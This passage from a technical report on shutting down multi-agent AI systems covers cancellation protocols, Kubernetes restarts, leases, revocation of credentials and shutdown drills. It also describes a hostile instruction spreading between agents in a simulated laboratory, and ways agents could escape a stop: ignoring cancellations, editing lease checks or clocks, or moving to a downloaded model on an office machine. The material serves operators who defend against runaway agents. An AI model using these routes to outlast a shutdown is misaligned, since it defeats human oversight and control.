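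This result does not establish that a team with an orchestrator is the hardest to disrupt. Huang and colleagues say the team held up because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same question and could compare them. On this explanation, the protection comes from duplicated work at least as much as from the hierarchy. Anthropic's lead agent gives its workers different parts of a search, so it often has no second answer to compare. The study also tested only two systems of each kind, too few to separate the effect of the structure from the quirks of particular systems.

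Faults did more damage in agents that assigned work than in agents that carried it out. A two-agent team that wrote code scored 29.3 out of 100 when the agent following instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. A five-agent team scored 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. These differences are small but consistent with the network result that some members matter more than others.

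Teams could also recover from a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues told each agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that checked and corrected every message. In a three-agent coding team, a faulty coder had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and these two measures raised it to 75.0. Inserted errors sometimes improved the result, because when one agent asked another to fix an obvious mistake, the second agent also fixed an older bug. Sabotaging one agent is therefore an unreliable way to stop a team, particularly if its members check each other's work.

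A hostile instruction can outlast the agent that first received it. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an agent that controlled the laboratory's robot. After the agents had handled two messages, the researchers sent one of the other five an instruction to start a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. The instruction therefore normally had to pass from agent to agent before it could do harm.

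Without any defence, the laboratory survived 76.7% of the runs. In the rest, a message to one agent was enough to destroy it. The agents mostly reworded the instruction when they passed it on, so a filter that searched for the original text would have missed many of the copies. Ending the first agent after it had sent its messages would have left the harmful goal in the other agents' memories.

The best defence that Peigné and colleagues tried was to give each agent a false memory of having received a malicious message, refused it and warned the other agents. With this defence, the laboratory survived 90% of the runs. General safety instructions did nearly as well, at 87% to 88%, but unlike the false memories, they also made the agents suspicious of unusual but harmless requests. Agents accepted 87.1% of such requests with no defence, 52.3% when instructed to beware of suspicious messages,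 and 60.7% when also instructed to act against their spread.

A message telling an agent to stop in the middle of a task may also look to it like an unusual request. Peigné and colleagues did not test stop orders. But if seven agents accepted stop orders at the same rates as unusual requests, independently of each other, all seven would stop about 38% of the time with no defence and about 1% with the instruction to beware. Protecting a team against hostile messages could make it harder to stop by message, so an operator needs to test the defence and the stop order together.

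Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at spotting bad messages. Neither experiment involved removing an agent or trying to shut down a team, so neither provides a value for q or R.

### One switch for many agents

The 37% figure for 100 agents assumes that each stop succeeds or fails independently of the others. That assumption is often false, and the most serious objection to the argument starts there. If 100 agents call the same model service through the same account, closing the account leaves all of them without a model. The chance that this single action succeeds is the same for ten agents as for 10,000.

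Suppose that closing a shared account stops all the agents 95% of the time, while stopping an agent individually works 99% of the time. With up to five agents, individual stops are more likely to stop them all. With six or more, closing the account is more likely to do so. With 100 agents, closing the account still works 95% of the time, while individual stops catch every agent only 37% of the time.

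Closing the account also cuts off agents that are on no list. Replacements fail too, because a new agent on the same account has no access to a model either, so R falls to zero for as long as the account stays closed. Stored progress remains, so the job can resume if someone reopens the account before the operator has cleared the task list and ended the recovery software.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the new security risks of multi-agent systems to coordination and shared resources rather than to failures of isolated agents. On this view, the same coordination and shared resources that let trouble spread through a group also let an operator act on the whole group. *Network resilience* describes a similar weakness in networks that depend on one another. Failures pass between them, and they can collapse abruptly where a single network would break down more gradually.

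If each of 100 agents has a separate stop that works 99% of the time, one agent keeps running on average, and rarely more than three do. A single shared switch with the same reliability also leaves one agent running on average, but it stops all of them 99 times out of 100 and none of them the other time. An operator who relies on a shared switch therefore needs another method ready.

Several dependencies can make agents easier or harder to stop, depending on whether the agents can substitute one for another. If each agent needs a model service, a credential and a network route, cutting any one of them is enough. With three such cuts, each 95% reliable and independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is 99.99%. If the agents can instead switch between three model services, the operator has to cut off all three, and the chance of success falls to 86%. The operator should therefore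 check whether the agents have a substitute for each dependency in the inventory.

The objection is strongest when one organisation runs all the agents on one model account, however they divide their work. Most orchestrators with workers run this way, as do many trees and systems with shared stores. Shutting off the account helps most with trees, where orphans may be running that no other agent has on record. In a system with a shared store, the switch to use is the model account, because agents can finish their current task without the store.

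How easily a bidding network can be stopped depends on whose accounts the bidders use. If all the bidders belong to one company and use its account, closing that account works as well as it does for an orchestrator. If newcomers can join with their own accounts, closing the first company's account removes only that company's bidders, and the others can take over their tasks. Systems that hand tasks between organisations are harder for the operator to stop, because nobody can close every organisation's accounts.

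Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on three families of models. Each family serves a great many separate accounts, so shutting down a whole family to stop one group of agents would cut off every other customer too. Closing a single account would stop only that customer's agents.

Agents that run on downloaded weights have no model service to close, whatever their pattern. If they share a data centre, a network route or a credential, cutting off that one shared resource can still stop or at least contain them. If each runs on a different person's computer with its own connection, the independent calculation applies again.

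In the estimate, then, n should be the number of separate switches that have to work, which may be much smaller than the number of agents. With 1,200 agents and switches that are each 99% reliable, the chance of a complete stop is 99% if all the agents depend on one account and 96% if they are divided among four. If they run on 1,200 home computers, each with its own copy of the model, the chance is about one in 170,000.

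## Send the stop and confirm that it has worked

Once an operator knows where the agents are and how many separate switches have to work, they can begin the stop. The order of the steps matters because the system keeps reacting while it is being shut down. For example, if the operator stops the workers first, their orchestrator may replace them.

Suppose a company's support agents have started issuing refunds that its policy does not allow, one of several failures for which the trade publication TechTarget describes a kill switch. The 156 agents form a tree. One agent at the top directs five others, each of those directs five more, and each of these 25 directs five of its own. The operator should take the following steps in order:

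1. **Block new agents.** Some agents in the tree have permission to start others, and the operator has to withdraw it in the software that launches them. Telling the agents not to start any more works only if they comply.
2. **Disable automatic restarts.** Loops, schedules, retry queues and recovery software all have to stay off until the end of the procedure. Pausing them is better than deleting them, because their settings are evidence.
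3. **Tell the agents to finish or halt.** Every agent gets a deadline and one of two orders. "Finish" suits an action that does more harm when it is half done, such as updating a customer's record. "Halt" suits an action that is itself the problem, such as paying an improper refund.
4. **End the remaining processes by force** once the deadline has passed.
5. **Deal with half-finished actions**, such as refunds that an agent requested but never recorded.
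6. **Check** that the job passes all four tests of a completed stop at the same time.

If money is leaving quickly, the company may not want to wait for a deadline. It can skip the third step and force the agents to stop at once, or it can first cut them off from the payment service and then work through the remaining steps. For smaller faults, TechTarget suggests milder measures, such as suspending one session while the others carry on.

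### Asking an agent to stop

Cooperative cancellation is a request for a program to stop itself. The program can first finish writing a file, release a task it has claimed and report how far it got. But it has to receive the request, notice it and act on it, and an agent may ignore it. Forced termination doesn't need the program's cooperation, because the operating system stops running it, possibly halfway through an action.

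Two common protocols define cancel messages for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, possibly at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque. The sender sees a description of the agent, a task number and the state of the task, but not its model, tools or plan.

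To cancel a task in A2A, the sender passes the task's ID to the agent working on it. Under the A2A specification, the agent tries to cancel the task but may not succeed, since the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the agent can't cancel it. If the task has ended, the agent returns an error. Tasks waiting for a person's input or for authorisation look inactive but can resume when the answer arrives, so the operator has to cancel them too.

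A worker may still be running even after the reply "canceled" arrives. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a manual page for software that supports A2A, warns that this status only acknowledges the intention to cancel.

*Cancellation* (2026) sets out the rules for cancelling ordinary requests, such as a single web search, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that made a request can cancel it by sending a message that contains the request's number. The server should then stop work on the request and send no response. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the number, has already finished or can't cancel that kind of request.

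A program may cancel only its own requests, so an operator at a separate console can't send a cancellation message to stop an agent's search. If the agent reaches the server over HTTP, the operator can instead end the agent's process, because the server must treat the lost connection as a cancellation. The search then stops only if the tool responds to the cancellation. The official Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, for example, does not end a tool's code by force, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation itself.

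Under the protocol's Tasks extension, the server can answer a request for a longer job with a task number and continue the work in the background, and the agent collects the result later. Because the work doesn't depend on the agent staying connected, it can continue after an operator has ended the agent. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* recommends that agents store task numbers where they will survive a crash.

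The operator therefore has to cancel each background task separately. The server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work, so the task may still finish normally. The specification also lets the sender delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is reasonable for a program that no longer needs the result, but an operator who does it loses the number needed to check on the task afterwards.

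The number may also be impossible to get back from the server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after both protocols, notes that the July 2026 revision of MCP dropped the command for listing tasks. A2A has such a command, but it returns only the tasks that the caller's account is allowed to see.

The defence company Anduril handles refusals better in its task manager. The software cancels a task immediately if no agent has received it yet. Otherwise it passes the cancellation request to the agent, which must either report that the task has ended or reject the request and explain why. An explicit refusal is more useful to an operator than no answer, because it identifies the agents that the operator will have to stop by force.

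### When a deleted agent comes back

Forcing a program to stop has its own complications on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, each with one or more containers. Suppose each support agent has its own pod.

When a pod is deleted, Kubernetes normally marks it as terminating and sends the main process in each container a signal to stop (Raveendran, 2024). Kubernetes then kills any process still running after a grace period, which is 30 seconds by default. An agent that still needs 45 seconds to complete a refund would therefore be killed partway through, unless someone had set a longer grace period.

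The pod may then come back, because Kubernetes has recovery software at several levels:

- If the operator ends only the process inside a pod, software on that machine can restart the container, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*.
- If the operator deletes the pod, a controller called a ReplicaSet can replace it. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes its purpose as keeping a set number of identical pods running.
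- If the operator deletes the ReplicaSet, a higher controller called a Deployment, which usually manages it, will create another.

The operator has to find the highest controller and either delete it or set its number of pods to zero. An autoscaler, which adjusts the number of pods to the workload, can have a minimum. In Kubernetes' example the minimum is three, so if an operator cut the number to one, the autoscaler would soon raise it back to three.

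Deleting a Kubernetes controller also deletes its pods by default, but the "orphan" option leaves them running. A new ReplicaSet with matching settings will adopt them. To keep one agent for examination, an investigator can detach its pod from the controller by changing the pod's labels. Kubernetes then starts a replacement unless the operator also lowers the number of pods.

### Actions caught in the middle

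Suppose a worker asks the payment service for a $40 refund and the operator stops the worker a moment later. The worker's notes still list the refund as pending, but the payment service has paid it. Any agent that later resumes from those notes will pay the customer twice.

Cancelling the request instead can produce the same result. An MCP cancel message may arrive after the server has done the work, and under the protocol, the sender should ignore any response that arrives later. With the Ruby toolkit, the server doesn't send the response if the tool finishes after detecting the cancellation. The refund can therefore go through and leave no record on the agent's side.

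The operator has to compare the agents' notes with the payment service's own records. If every refund request has a unique number, and the service won't process the same number twice, the operator can safely resend any request that may not have gone through. For databases and files, TechTarget suggests rolling back to a known safe state. A rollback can correct a customer's record, but it can't recall an email the customer has already read.

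Some of the leftovers are claims on tasks and locks on files, which need clearing before the work can resume. If an operator clears them before every agent has stopped, any agent still running can take the released tasks.

### Reaching 156 agents

The simplest way to reach the whole tree is to give the order to the agent at the top and have every agent pass it on to its workers. Suppose that the top agent receives the order for certain and that each message below it has a 2% chance of failing. An agent on the lowest level gets the order only if three messages in a row arrive, which happens about 94% of the time. The average number of agents reached is

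1 + 5 × 0.98 + 25 × 0.98² + 125 × 0.98³ ≈ 147.6

so about eight keep working. The number varies a lot between attempts. A failed message to an agent on the lowest level misses one agent, but a failed message to one of the first five misses 31. If the agents above them then stop as ordered, those 31 become orphans.

Alternatively, the operator can keep a register of all agents and contact each one directly. If each try has a 0.02 chance of failing, the chance of missing a given agent after three independent tries is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The average number missed among all 156 agents is about 0.001.

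| How the order travels | One try per message | Three tries per message |
|---|---|---|
| From agent to agent down the tree | 8.4 agents missed on average | 0.003 |
| Directly, from a complete register | 3.1 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra tries, at least when failures are random. The register matters more when an agent in the middle of the tree has crashed. If that agent was one of the first five, no number of tries will get the order through it to the 30 agents below, but the operator can still use the register to contact them directly. Tries are also often not independent. If a machine has no network connection, all three tries will fail.

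If 2% of the agents are missing from the register, the stop order misses about three agents however often the operator sends it. The software that launches agents should therefore write each entry before the agent starts, so that a crash between the two steps leaves an entry without an agent rather than an unregistered agent. Each entry should include the machine, the process, the agent that requested the new one, and the numbers of any background tasks.

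TechTarget also recommends pushing the order to the agents through a messaging service such as Redis, because this is faster than waiting for each agent to check for orders. But Redis doesn't keep publish-and-subscribe messages for recipients that are offline, so an agent that loses its connection for ten seconds can miss the order. Agents should therefore also check the register regularly.

### Permission that runs out

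An operator can stop a job without reaching every agent by giving each one a lease, which is permission to act for a limited time. Agents renew their leases while the job is running, and the operator stops the job by refusing all renewals. An agent that receives no reply must also stop when its lease expires, so a lost message doesn't prevent the shutdown.

Suppose leases last 60 seconds, the agents' clocks can be wrong by up to 2 seconds, and no action takes longer than 30 seconds. In the worst case, an agent renews its lease just before the operator stops renewals at 12:00:00. The lease expires at 12:01:00, but the agent's clock is 2 seconds slow, so the agent treats the lease as valid until 12:01:02. If it starts its longest action at the last moment, that action ends at 12:01:32. All agents that comply with their leases therefore stop acting within 92 seconds of the operator stopping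 renewals.

If agents start an action only when at least 30 seconds remain on the lease, the limit falls to 62 seconds. Either way, the 30 seconds must be a strict maximum, because a tool that keeps reporting progress could otherwise hold an action open indefinitely. The Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules recommend a maximum waiting time regardless of reported progress. When that time runs out, the agent stops waiting and sends a cancellation, but the tool may ignore it, so the tool needs its own time limit.

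Leases also help with orphans. If each agent must renew its lease through the agent that started it, losing one agent in the middle of a tree stops every agent below it. Agents that renew with a central service can survive such a loss, but operators can use the service's renewal log to find any that are missing from the register.

The main drawback of leases is that healthy agents also stop whenever renewals fail. TechTarget still recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if the software controlling it loses its network connection. A ten-minute lease would let agents work through a short outage, but a stop command could then need up to 632 seconds to take effect.

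All of this assumes that the lease has an effect on the agent. If the agent's own software enforces it, the guarantee fails in several situations:

- The machine freezes just after the software has checked the lease. When it starts again five minutes later, the software goes straight on to the action without another check.
- A bug skips the check, or the clock is wrong by more than the allowed 2 seconds.
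- The agent edits its own software or the clock, or ends the program that enforces the lease, much as one of Carlini's agents accidentally ended its own loop.
- The agent has started a background program that has no lease.

The payment service should therefore check the lease against its own clock and refuse any request with an expired lease. Stopping refunds then doesn't depend on the agent's clock or software. Short-lived credentials work in much the same way. Lease checks protect only the services that perform them, so an agent with an expired lease could still edit files on its own machine.

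### Why silence is not proof

An agent's silence does not confirm that it has stopped, because the agent could also be waiting to retry, running a long calculation or working on a machine that has lost its connection. The protocols also make silence the normal result of a cancellation. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells developers to expect no further updates on a task after cancelling it, and an MCP server should not answer a cancelled request.

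The Kubernetes pod list can also be misleading. A pod marked "Terminating" may still be running, because the status shows only that someone asked for its deletion. Katz (2024), in a conference talk on shutting down pods, calls "Terminating" a fake status because it reflects only a recorded deletion time.

Force deletion is even less reliable as evidence that an agent has stopped. Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for the machine to confirm that the pod has ended, and *Termination of Pods* warns that the program may keep running indefinitely. *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that when pods have fixed identities, a replacement can start under the same name while the original is still running. The list then shows only one agent when two are running.

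Similarly, a machine that has lost its network connection may look dead from outside. Kubernetes marks the pods on an unresponsive machine for removal after a timeout, but if the machine is only disconnected, its agents can continue any work that needs no connection and resume the rest when it reconnects.

The operator therefore needs evidence from places where activity would leave a record. For the refund agents, these are the process list on each machine, the model account's usage log and the payment service's log. The operator also has to keep watching for longer than the longest timer in the system. Ten minutes without activity is weak evidence if an agent waits an hour before retrying a failed call, and the operator has to watch a nightly job past its next start time.

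### Counting acknowledgements

If agents can start new work for one another, an operator can't confirm that they have all stopped by asking each in turn whether it has finished. An idle agent may answer "finished" and then receive a new task from an agent that the operator hasn't asked yet. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for networks of computers that pass tasks to one another.

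In their method, each agent returns one signal for every task message it receives. It keeps separate counts of the signals it still has to return and the signals it is waiting for. It may return most signals at any time, but it must hold back the signal for the message that first brought it into the job until it has finished its own work, returned every other signal and received all the signals it is waiting for.

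In the example below, agent A starts the job, and agents B, C and D join later. Each cell gives the number of signals an agent owes, followed by the number it is waiting for.

| Event | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A sends tasks to B and C | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. B sends a task to D | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3. C also sends a task to D | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 4. D returns C's signal | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
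| 5. C finishes and signals A | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 6. D finishes and signals B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 7. B, already finished, signals A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the fifth event, C is idle and has signalled A, but D may still be working on the task that C sent. A does not conclude that the job is over, because it is still waiting for B's signal, and B can't send that until it receives D's signal. If D now gave C another task, C would rejoin the job and would later have to signal D.

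The method works because the agents still involved form a tree with A at the root. Each agent in the tree except A must still send a signal to the agent that brought it in, so A is waiting for at least one signal as long as any other agent is involved. When A is waiting for none, the job has ended. Once the work is over, no new signals become due and each signal sent reduces the number outstanding, so A learns of the end after a finite number of steps.

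An operator can use the same bookkeeping for a stop order. Each agent confirms the order only after it has stopped its own work and every agent it passed the order to has confirmed. A single confirmation from the top agent then covers the whole tree of support agents, but not any orphans that the order never reached.

Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold during an incident. The most important is that reports are accurate. If D signals B while D is still working, because of a bug or otherwise, A will announce that the job has ended while it is still running.

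A crash has the opposite effect. If D crashes after the fourth event, B waits forever and A never reports that the job has ended. A lost signal has the same effect. This is the safer mistake for an operator, since it leads to further investigation. The operator can resolve the deadlock by checking D's machine and, if the process has ended, cancelling the signal B is waiting for.

Dijkstra and Scholten also assume that each agent sends a finite number of messages and eventually sends its signals. Carlini's endless loops would break the first condition. An idle agent must also stay idle until a message arrives, a rule stated in Shankar's (2018) teaching outline, *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*. An agent that wakes up on a timer breaks this rule. The count therefore can't be trusted without the first two steps of the stopping procedure, which block new agents and disable restarts.

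The counting has to begin when the job does, and the job has to have a single starting point. Later algorithms relax both requirements, so an operator could start using one during an incident. The operator would still need a way to exchange reports with the agents, and the count would still miss any agent that entered the job by an unrecorded route.

### Checking a sample of machines

Searching machines directly doesn't depend on the agents' reports. It takes a long time if there are many machines, so an operator may want to start with a sample. Suppose the company has 10,000 machines, and a search of 300 chosen at random finds no surviving agents.

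If an operator searches 300 of the 10,000 machines at random and finds no survivors, they can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 100 machines have survivors. If 100 machines had one, each random choice would have a 99% chance of missing them, and all 300 choices would miss them with a probability of about 0.99^300, or 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of machines searched gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible share of machines with survivors, here 3/300, or 1%.

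| Result the operator wants to rule out, with 95% confidence | Machines to search out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| About 100 or more machines with survivors | 300 |
| Ten or more | 2,600 |
| Even one | 9,500 |

Checking a sample of machines can show that a stop has mostly worked, but finding the last running agent takes a nearly complete search. If one surviving agent could restart the whole group, the operator should search every machine that had permission to start agents or access to the payment service. Sampling is more suitable for the other machines, where a surviving agent could do less.

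The calculation also assumes that the search finds every survivor in the sample. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to about 200 machines. The sample can't include an employee's laptop that isn't on the list of 10,000.

### Drills

Operators can find many of these problems before an emergency. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills that cover different kinds of failure. The drills should measure response time, verify that the agents' credentials no longer work and confirm that an agent can't bypass or ignore the stop.

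The company could run the refund agents against a test copy of the payment service and stop them without warning the staff on duty. In one drill, it could crash an agent in the middle of the tree just before sending the stop order. In another, it could disconnect a machine and reconnect it after the staff think the stop is complete. In a third, it could send the order while several refunds are in progress and check whether the staff can work out which of them went through.

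Several intervals are worth timing separately:

- from the first sign of trouble to the decision to stop, which often depends on finding someone with the authority to decide;
- from the decision to the moment when nobody can start new agents;
- from the order to the last acknowledgement, and from there to the end of the last process;
- from the order to the last refund in the payment service's log, which shows how long the agents could still do harm;
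- from the restart of an agent to the moment when the staff find and stop it;
- from the end of the last process to the point where the staff can show that all four tests hold.

The slowest agent's stopping time matters more than the average. If 155 agents stop within five seconds and the last takes four minutes, the average is less than seven seconds, but the whole system takes four minutes to stop.

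Staff can also use drills to estimate q and R for the calculations in the previous section. They can estimate q from the share of agents that stop on the first attempt, and R from the average number of agents that each survivor restarts before the staff stop it.

One perfect drill is not enough to show that stops are reliable. The limit calculated earlier for 100 agents was one miss in 10,000 stops. To show with 95% confidence that separate stops meet that limit, the company would need about 30,000 in a row without a miss, or 300 perfect drills with 100 agents each. It is more practical to plan for a second round of stops and use the drills to learn why some agents keep running after the first.

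The organisers can also hide harmless test agents and leave them off the register. If the staff find 18 out of 20, their searches catch about 90% of survivors of that kind, so the limit of 100 machines in the sampling example rises to about 110. The two missed agents may be more useful than the percentage, because staff can find out where they were running and include those places in the next search.

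## Cut off model access, credentials, network and computers

An operator can stop agents that ignore a stop order, or that nobody has found, by cutting off something they need. The agents don't have to cooperate, because a service, network or machine enforces the cut. An operator can do this at six layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | Unrelated work it stops | Agents that escape |
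|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The account holder and the model company | At each agent's next model call | Everything else on the same account | Agents with another account or a downloaded model; scripts that agents have already started |
| Credentials | Whoever issues them | From the next request to many hours, depending on the type | Every person and program using the same credential | Agents with a copied, derived or different credential |
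| Tools | The team that runs the tool, or a gateway in front of it | At the next tool call | Staff and other agents using the tool | Agents that bypass the gateway; work the tool has already accepted |
| Network | The company's network team or its provider | Within seconds, if the rule is ready and also closes open connections | Other traffic on the same route | Agents that need no connection or have another route |
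| Cloud account | The account's administrators and the cloud company | Often within a minute to block access; longer to shut down machines | Everything else in the account | Agents in other accounts or on the company's own computers |
| Physical machines | Whoever owns the machine or the building | Seconds, once someone reaches the switch | Everything else on the machine | Copies elsewhere; agents that restart when the power returns |

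These times assume that someone with the right permissions is on duty. Only shutting down machines, in the last two rows, ends the agents' processes. After any other cut, the agents keep running without the access they lost, and they may keep retrying until it is restored.

A network cut has to be enforced somewhere the agents can't change it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends enforcing network limits outside the machines the agents control. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could turn off the firewall on its own machine. The paper also recommends blocking all destinations by default and treating servers that supply software packages as possible ways out. Companies often leave those servers reachable when they block everything else.

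In a cloud account, programs often work under a role, a set of permissions that the cloud company grants for one session at a time. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a session's credentials last an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses. An administrator can revoke all of a role's sessions at once, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this locks out every current user of the role, who may lose unsaved work. The revocation also covers sessions that start within about 30 seconds after the order. An agent that takes on the role after that gets a working session, so the administrator also has to withdraw the agent's permission to use the role. Revoking sessions doesn't disable long-term keys or stop programs already running on rented machines, which the operator has to shut down separately.

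*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes physically containing a runaway system by acting on data centres, networks and power supplies. Containment allows the system to survive, as long as it can't operate freely. Turning a machine off erases its working memory, so an investigator may prefer to unplug the network cable and leave the machine on.

### Why a revoked credential may still work

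Programs often get access to a service through OAuth, a standard in which an issuing server gives the program a token to show with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of token. One refers to a record on the issuing server, which the service must look up each time. The other is self-contained and carries its permissions, expiry time and digital signature.

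A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), by the security company ERNW, services that rely on Microsoft's identity system normally check the signature and read the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. They therefore don't find out when the issuer has revoked a token.

Suppose an agent receives a one-hour token at 12:00. The operator revokes the token at 12:05 and stops the last agent at 12:06. A script that the agent left behind can still use the token until 13:00, 54 minutes after the last agent stopped.

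Under the OAuth standard, a server returns the same success code when asked to revoke an invalid token as when it revokes a valid one. An operator who pastes in the wrong string will therefore see a success message while the real token still works.

Many programs also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for getting new access tokens. Revoking it stops the program from using it to get more, but if the issuer can't revoke access tokens, the current ones keep working until they expire.

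Delegation creates more tokens to find and revoke. In some systems, an agent can make a token with narrower permissions for a worker without contacting the issuer, and the worker can do the same for its own workers, so the issuer may have no record of these tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, calls revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved".

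Work can also continue after the token that authorised it is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has reserved something with a provider and put a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. A remote worker then reads the message and completes the reservation. To prevent this, the provider has to refuse work that depends on the revoked permission.

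Revoking every permission that the agent passed on could stop legitimate work, because the remote worker may also be working for someone else with valid permission. Zhu and Wang propose letting the worker continue only under that separate permission. They also recommend recording the result as undetermined when evidence is missing, instead of treating a timeout as success.

### The price of faster revocation

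Suppose 200 agents change prices in an online shop's database, each making one change a minute. They all use the same key to get database tokens, which expire at evenly spread times. The company revokes the key but leaves the agents running. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Price changes after revocation | The same, if agents work ten times as fast | Requests to the issuer per hour at normal speed |
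|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 6,000 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Five-minute tokens | 500 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Tokens good for ten changes | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Central check before every change | Almost none | Almost none | 12,000 |

Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often, and if the issuer were down for more than five minutes, every agent in the second row would lose access. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its office services, but according to its *Continuous access evaluation*, they made the services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risks.

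Central checking stops access almost at once, but every change has to wait for the check. If the shared checking service fails, the database must either refuse all changes or accept them unchecked. Delegation can make the delay longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that when a system allows revocation at any branch of a delegation tree, the delay depends on the tree's depth.

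Limiting how many times a token can be used helps most with fast agents. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 more calls with a token that lasted 60 steps, 500 when a revocation notice took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a token limited to 50 calls. But in a second simulation, with ten slower agents, call-limited tokens allowed 32 calls on average, compared with 30 for tokens that expired after a set time and 15 for revocation notices. Parakhin also points out that limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the harm a single call can do, such as deleting a database.

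Microsoft's alternative to short-lived tokens is to have the issuer notify services when it revokes someone's access. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response, but a notice can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, but that depends on the notice arriving. A service that misses it could accept the token for up to 27 hours longer than it would accept a one-hour token.

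A revocation notice can also get lost after the system has reported success. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested eight gateways between agents and their tools. Two servers received each revocation, and each had to pass it on to four of the gateways. When the researchers blocked one server's connection to its gateways, both servers still confirmed and stored the revocation. Of 225 calls in total, 112 went to the four cut-off gateways, which allowed them all. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines.

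Roughly half of the calls got through because of how Liu and colleagues divided them between the gateways, so that share isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. In a smaller test, they gave an agent ten tasks, twice each. When the revocation reached all the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When it reached only some, the agent got 344 calls through and made 145 changes to files or databases.

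Liu and colleagues therefore divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice and gets confirmation of delivery. The receiving server stores the notice, the gateways enforce it, and the agents' changes stop. They count a revocation as complete only if every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed enforcement and a separate check finds no changes during a set period. An operator can apply this standard to the price agents by checking the database itself. However, a gateway missing from the list could still let changes through.

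The operator also has to choose between a shared key and a separate credential for each agent. With separate credentials, the company can stop one faulty agent and see in the logs which agent changed a price. But someone has to register 200 agents and keep the list up to date. Stopping them all takes 200 revocations, and if each has an independent 99% chance of working, the chance that all succeed is about 13%.

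A group control removes most of this disadvantage. In Microsoft's *Agent identities*, each agent has its own identity but comes from a shared template, and an administrator can disable all the agents made from that template at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a similar command that would revoke all of a user's tokens in a single request.

### Cutting off the 200 agents

The 200 price agents also share one hosted model and run in three cloud accounts, which hold 90, 70 and 40 of them. The shop's customer chatbot uses the same model account, the shop's website reads prices with the same shared key, and its payment page runs in the largest cloud account. The database accepts tokens that last one hour.

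Closing the model account is the best first step. If each model reply contains at most one price change, the agents can make no more than 200 further changes, compared with about 6,000 if the company only revokes the key. Closing the account also stops the chatbot, which the company could have avoided by giving the agents their own model account.

Closing the largest cloud account stops 90 agents and the payment page. If the other 110 agents take tasks from a shared list, they can still finish all the work, but it takes about 1.8 times as long. Closing all three accounts stops every agent and everything else the company hosts there.

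Now suppose that 20 of the agents in the smallest cloud account move to a workstation in the office and run a downloaded model.

| What the company cuts | All 200 use the hosted model | 20 use a downloaded model in the office | Unrelated work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | All lose the model | 180 lose the model, 20 continue | The chatbot |
| Largest cloud account | 90 stop, 110 continue | 90 stop, 110 continue | The payment page |
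| All three cloud accounts | All stop | 180 stop, 20 continue | Everything else hosted there |
| Shared key | All lose the database within an hour | All lose the database within an hour | The website's price display |
| Office network | No effect on the agents | 20 lose the database, 180 continue | Staff internet access |

Closing the model account now leaves the 20 office agents running. They still make 1,200 price changes an hour and may take over the other agents' tasks, but the account's usage log falls to zero, so the shutdown looks more successful than it is.

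Revoking the key still cuts off all 200 agents, but each one loses access only when its token expires. If the database can reject every token issued through that key, the company should do so as well as close the model account. Rejecting the tokens protects the prices from the office agents and from any script with a copied token. It doesn't stop the office agents from editing local files or using other credentials, so someone still has to end their processes or turn off the workstation. If the workstation belonged to someone else, the company could still reject its tokens but couldn't turn it off.

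### Products sold as kill switches

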